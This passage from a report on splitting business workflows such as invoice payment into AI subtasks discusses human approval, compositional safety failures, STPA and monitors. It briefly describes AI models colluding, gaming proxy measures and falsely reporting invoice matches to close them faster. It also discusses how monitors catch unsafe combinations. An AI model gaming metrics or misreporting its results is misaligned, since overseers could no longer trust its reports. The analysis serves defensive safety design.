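A person can also save time by checking a series of steps once, at the end. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this choice. An AI carries out several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a worker checks only the last result. If it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. Let *t* be the time the worker spends on each attempt, and let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the AI's success rates on the *n* steps. The expected time is:

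time = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but doesn't make each check longer. In one of their examples, three steps have these properties, with times in minutes for illustration:

| Step | Time to do by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

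If the worker considers each step separately, the best choice is to do A and B by hand and leave C to the AI. This takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and the worker checks only C, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI fails at B most of the time and needs an average of 3.9 attempts at the full sequence, but the worker never has to do or check A.

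The order of the steps also matters. In another example, putting two steps that the AI does fairly well next to each other reduces the total time from 28 to about 24, because one check can then cover both. Demirer and colleagues also found that real AI use tends to cover consecutive steps in business processes and occupations, which fits the model but doesn't show that the checks at the end catch enough errors.

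The model assumes that the worker's check finds every error and that a failed attempt wastes only time. Both assumptions are reasonable for something like a draft report, which the worker can discard, but much less so if the chain includes an action that staff can't undo. In the three-step example, the AI fails 2.9 times on average before it succeeds. The chain would lose its advantage if each failure also did damage worth more than about seven minutes of the worker's time, and a wrong payment can easily cost far more than that.

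The company can get most of the benefit of three separate reviews from a single review just before the first irreversible action, the payment. The system reads the email, extracts the fields, matches the order and recommends a decision, then waits for the clerk's review before it pays. If the clerk sees the original invoice beside the proposed payment, this review can also catch extraction errors. It would then cost $3 and prevent up to $16.80 of loss, nearly as much as the $16.92 prevented by three reviews costing $9. If the clerk saw only the extracted amount and the purchase order, the invoice for 20,000 kroner would still pass review.

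A single check at the end may also need a more skilled reviewer. In the model, the worker needs only the skills to check the final result, so a firm might hire someone less qualified. But IMDA warns that reviewers need enough expertise to judge what the agent has done, citing people who use AI to write software they couldn't assess. A clerk who has never matched invoices by hand may not recognise a plausible but wrong match.

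### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally recommends human approval only for consequential actions. IMDA suggests it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and says users could set further limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. On a strict reading, a clerk would have to approve every supplier reply, although reviewing one costs $3 and prevents $0.12 of loss. The company could instead let the system send fixed messages, such as a confirmation of receipt, without approval and require approval for replies that accept a price or admit a mistake.

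IMDA also advises that approval requests be short, make the risk clear and avoid long logs. Reviewers should be able to edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and the organisation can require a written reason for a high-risk action. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action. For one open-source agent, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals in the surrounding system where possible, not through the prompt.

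Tencent, another of IMDA's case studies, varies how long an approval lasts. Its coding agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. This reduces the number of requests, but the system requests approval again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one. For complex commands, it explains in plain language what the command will do, including any side effects.

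*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The agents' approval adds little if they make the same mistakes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies' examples of actions that need human approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

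The agencies ask for automatic checks far more often than for human ones. They want software to check an agent's authority each time it acts, since a decision made when the system started may no longer be valid. They also recommend live monitoring, the ability to interrupt a task, and ways to audit and reverse it afterwards. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the case to a person.

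The joint guidance is stricter about which work to automate, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its warning scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments. A company that followed the guidance would let the invoice system prepare each payment but leave the clerk to release it.

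## Harms that no single subtask shows

Checks, permission limits and approvals each act on one subtask. Some researchers argue more broadly that dividing work into narrow subtasks makes AI safer in itself. The case for this is good, but it doesn't cover harm from subtasks that are each done correctly but combine badly.

### The safety case for narrow subtasks

Meyerson and colleagues end their account of MAKER with a version of this argument. If each call has one small, clearly defined purpose, developers can limit what the model sees and what it can affect, and can audit its work more easily. Calls that work independently are also less able to collude towards a harmful result. If small models can do most of the work, a company can avoid the harmful behaviour that may come with more powerful ones. These benefits depend on whether people can split important real jobs into such small steps,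 and the puzzle experiment didn't test any of the safety claims.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already made a similar case for far more capable systems. He argued that a large collection of task-focused services, including services that develop new services, could provide the same range of abilities as a single general agent with its own goals, which much of the writing on advanced AI had assumed. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Developers could test a component separately, without wondering whether a larger agent had a reason to deceive them. They could also have different systems propose answers and criticise each other's proposals.

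According to Drexler, collusion is easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and harder among many diverse systems that each make a single decision, especially if one defector can spoil the plan. MAKER meets some of the conditions that make collusion harder, since it uses a huge number of calls that keep no memory. But all its calls use the same model, and an answer needs only a lead of three votes, so one dissenting call can't block it. A set of validators from different model families, any of which can reject a result, is closer to the arrangement Drexler described.

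Drexler thought a system could have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. A translation system, for example, may need to know about chemistry, history and sport, but its only task is to translate the text. This weakens the argument for small models. Small models can also be easy to mislead, as Hagverdiyev's test of credentials showed.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation working on AI for literature reviews, applies process supervision to whole systems, not just to a model's reasoning. A process for reviewing medical studies might find candidate papers, check whether each describes a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. The results of a long-term forecast or policy may take decades to appear, and a capable system might learn to game whatever measure people use instead. People depend less on such measures if they understand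 each component's role and have good reasons to expect the component to perform it. Ought calls this "safety by construction". The approach is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

Ought also describes the main threat to this approach. Developers can almost always improve a score by training all the parts together on the final result, but the parts then lose their separate roles. Suppose the invoice company trained its models to maximise the share of invoices closed within a day. The matching call might learn to report a match whenever that closes the invoice faster, whether or not there is one. So besides dividing a system into named parts, developers have to train it in a way that keeps each part to its role.

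### Accidents without a faulty part

A system can cause an accident even if every part does its job. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes such an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

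Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve meets its specification, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing about the plant around it. She argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce constraints on how its parts interact. At the chemical plant, the missing constraint was that cooling must keep pace with the reaction, whatever else goes wrong.

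In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts using only three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues an explanation that mentions the appointment. All three tools worked correctly, and no attacker was involved. Doshi and colleagues still favour narrow agents, because developers can't easily write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. But their example shows that even a narrow agent needs rules about how its tools combine.

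The invoice system could fail in the same way. Suppose a fraudulent company sends an invoice for $4,800 of maintenance it never did. The company is already in the supplier file because the purchasing department confirmed that it exists and owns its bank account. It also has an open purchase order because a manager accepted its quote.

| Subtask | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The sender's address agrees with the supplier file | Pass |
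| Extract the fields | The amount has a currency, and the lines add up to the total | Pass |
| Match the purchase order | The supplier, service and price agree with an open order | Pass |
| Decide whether to pay | The amount is within the order, and nobody has paid this invoice before | Pass |
| Schedule the payment | The account is the one on file, and a clerk confirms that the payment agrees with the original invoice | Pass |
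| Reply to the supplier | The system sends a fixed message to the address on file | Pass |

All six results are correct, and the company still loses $4,800, because no subtask had to check whether anyone did the maintenance. A more accurate model, extra votes or narrower credentials would not have prevented the loss. The process lacked a rule that the company pays only for what it has received. Accountants often enforce this rule with a three-way match, which compares the invoice with both the order and a record of receipt.

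Limiting what each call sees also makes the fraud harder to notice. Someone who handled the whole purchase might wonder why a supplier with no history was charging for work that nobody had seen. The matching call sees only the extracted fields and the open orders, which contain nothing suspicious. A limited view therefore reduces the harm a call can do, but also its chance of recognising harm. Someone can also divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, so the job needs to be checked as a whole as well as in parts.

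### How often safe parts combine badly

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this problem in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, a rule gives everyone in an authorised group access to a list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Bob gets access to that account only if both updates are made.

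They tested pairs of updates to different components, without any attacker. They counted a pair only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and able to do its task. Then they applied both updates.

| Benchmark | Pairs that passed separately | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

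Testing every pair would still miss some failures. In 15 of 138 sets of three updates on the banking tasks, each update was safe alone and in every pair, but all three together were not. On Agent Security Bench, this happened in 3 of 578 sets.

The rates vary so much between benchmarks that a company can't use any of them as a forecast. All the tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and they covered updates to an agent, which are not the same as subtasks of a job. The experiment is still direct evidence that parts can each pass their own tests and be unsafe together.

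*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In its example, a forbidden result requires two capabilities, and two agents hold one each. Rules against combining certain permissions address the same danger, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known similar facts.

The paper's more useful contribution is a procedure for finding such combinations. A program starts with a list of a system's capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results to the list and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final list includes a forbidden result, the combination is unsafe. The procedure is fast, but it covers only the rules that someone has written. Writing them may be valuable in itself. For example, a designer who listed the conditions for a payment as "supplier on file,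 open order, matching invoice" might notice that receipt of the goods was missing.

Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained an action that needed several capabilities at once. Most such actions are harmless, as when a travel agent needs both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip, so the figure is not an estimate of how many runs are dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods.

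### Other risks that splitting adds

Each hand-off between subtasks is another place where data can be lost or altered. Six subtasks in sequence have five hand-offs, but six that can all message each other have 30 one-way channels to secure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) adds that dependencies between components can hide the cause of a failure and make it hard to reproduce.

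Safety features add interfaces. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. A developer who adds voting or extra validators to the invoice system should therefore test the code that combines their results as carefully as the validators themselves.

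The limited view that Meyerson and colleagues describe applies mainly to workers. A planner needs enough information about the job to divide it, and an aggregator can change the result after every worker has passed its check. In MAKER's multiplication experiment, the calls that proposed the first split had to include the whole problem. If an attacker or a mistake changes the plan, each worker may correctly do its part of the wrong job. The invoice system avoids most of this risk because ordinary code fixes its sequence of subtasks. A company that uses a model as its planner should not give it the workers' credentials, and should check the merged result as well as its parts.

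Using the same model for every subtask adds correlated errors, so Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* recommends testing agreement between agents instead of trusting it. The order of the subtasks can make this worse. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes cascades in which later agents adopt an early judgement whether or not it is right. If the matching call wrongly reports a match, a deciding call that sees only that report will probably accept it.

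Responsibility can also be so divided that nobody is accountable for the result. Leveson points out that a decision can be sensible for one department but unsafe for the whole organisation, and that people can't easily judge this when safety depends on decisions made elsewhere. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, a series of separate decisions cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff at the chemical plant, until any slight error could cause a major accident.

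In the maintenance fraud, purchasing verified the supplier, a manager accepted a quote and a clerk compared two documents. Each could show that they had followed instructions. One person should therefore be accountable for whether the company pays only what it owes, and have the authority to change any of the six subtasks. Even that person can't control a supplier's own agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* describes failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

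### Controls on the whole job

Leveson's approach includes a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding the constraints a system needs. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then consider how each control action could be unsafe, including by happening at the wrong time or not at all, and write constraints to prevent those cases. In the invoice system, one loss is paying for something that was never received, and one unsafe action is paying before anyone confirms receipt. The constraint is that the payment program must require that confirmation before it pays.

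Doshi and colleagues adapted this method to the calendar agent and derived two rules. An email must leave out anything private to someone other than its recipient, and each attendee must get one email about every change to an event. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some sequences of actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones and sending doubtful ones to the user. In a formal model of the system, a program checked every run up to a fixed length and found privacy leaks only without the rules. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software for a working agent, and the software would need private data to be labeled correctly.

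STPA can miss whatever the analysts leave out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI systems that people might lose control of, but covered only a simple arrangement and left systems with several agents for later work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

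Each invoice should keep one identifier from the first email to the final reply. The system stores every subtask's input, output, model version and check results under that identifier, along with the name of anyone who approved the subtask. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) supports this with an STPA of an AI tool that has its own validators, voting and final gate. It identified hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved validation errors. The payment program should therefore read the record and block payment if an earlier check is missing or failed. The paper's evidence comes from reasoning about a design, so it doesn't show how many accidents a record would prevent.

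**Limits on totals.** A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total paid. Suppose a supplier charges $600 a month, but its faulty software sends an invoice every working day, each time with a new number. Every invoice matches the standing order and its price, so the company pays $13,200 over 22 working days instead of $600. A limit of $1,200 a month on that order would stop the payments after the second one. The payment program has to keep the running total, because separate model calls don't have access to earlier invoices.

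The argument for such limits is mainly arithmetic, and the closest experimental evidence is the double payment in Hagverdiyev's pilot test. A total limit also caps losses from unforeseen causes. If the company limited payments to each new supplier to $2,000 in the first three months, it would hold the $4,800 maintenance invoice for investigation even if it had no reason to suspect fraud.

A final review before payment should go back to the original purpose and establish whether the company wanted this work, received it and owes this amount for it. Comparing the invoice with the order again would only repeat a check that the fraudulent invoice has already passed. The reviewer needs information from outside the chain of subtasks, such as confirmation from the person responsible for the building that the maintenance took place.

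The closest measured evidence comes from a monitor that Zhang and colleagues built. It maps the components that could interact dangerously and checks a combination before the resulting action takes effect. With it, at most 1.27% of the eligible pairs on any benchmark remained unsafe. At that rate, two of the 157 banking pairs would fail, compared with 22 before. The monitor had to run a safety check on only 20–34% of actions, and the agents remained about as useful. The result supports checking combinations just before an action, but the monitor checked for unsafe interactions between components, not for suppliers that had done no work.

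**Tests of the entire workflow.** Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. The 43 unsafe pairs that Zhang and colleagues found are good evidence that joint tests reveal failures that separate tests miss. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, though. With three components that each have *n* versions, the number of combinations across two or three components is:

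3*n*² + *n*³

If a system has three components with ten versions each, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions of two or three different components. Adding one more version of a single component creates another 120 combinations, so a company has to choose the most important ones to check.

Those cases should include both mistakes and attacks. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, classified 61 papers on safety: 23 covered only accidents, 29 covered only attacks, and nine covered both. Yet an attack can cause an accident, for example by changing a tool call that controls a machine.

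For the invoice system, the company could run invented jobs from the first email to a simulated bank payment. The set should include the invoice for 20,000 kroner, the daily bill and the maintenance that never happened, as well as plenty of genuine invoices. A test should pass only if the right amount reaches the right supplier, regardless of the results of individual checks. The company should rerun the whole set after any change to a prompt, model or rule, even if the change has passed its own tests.
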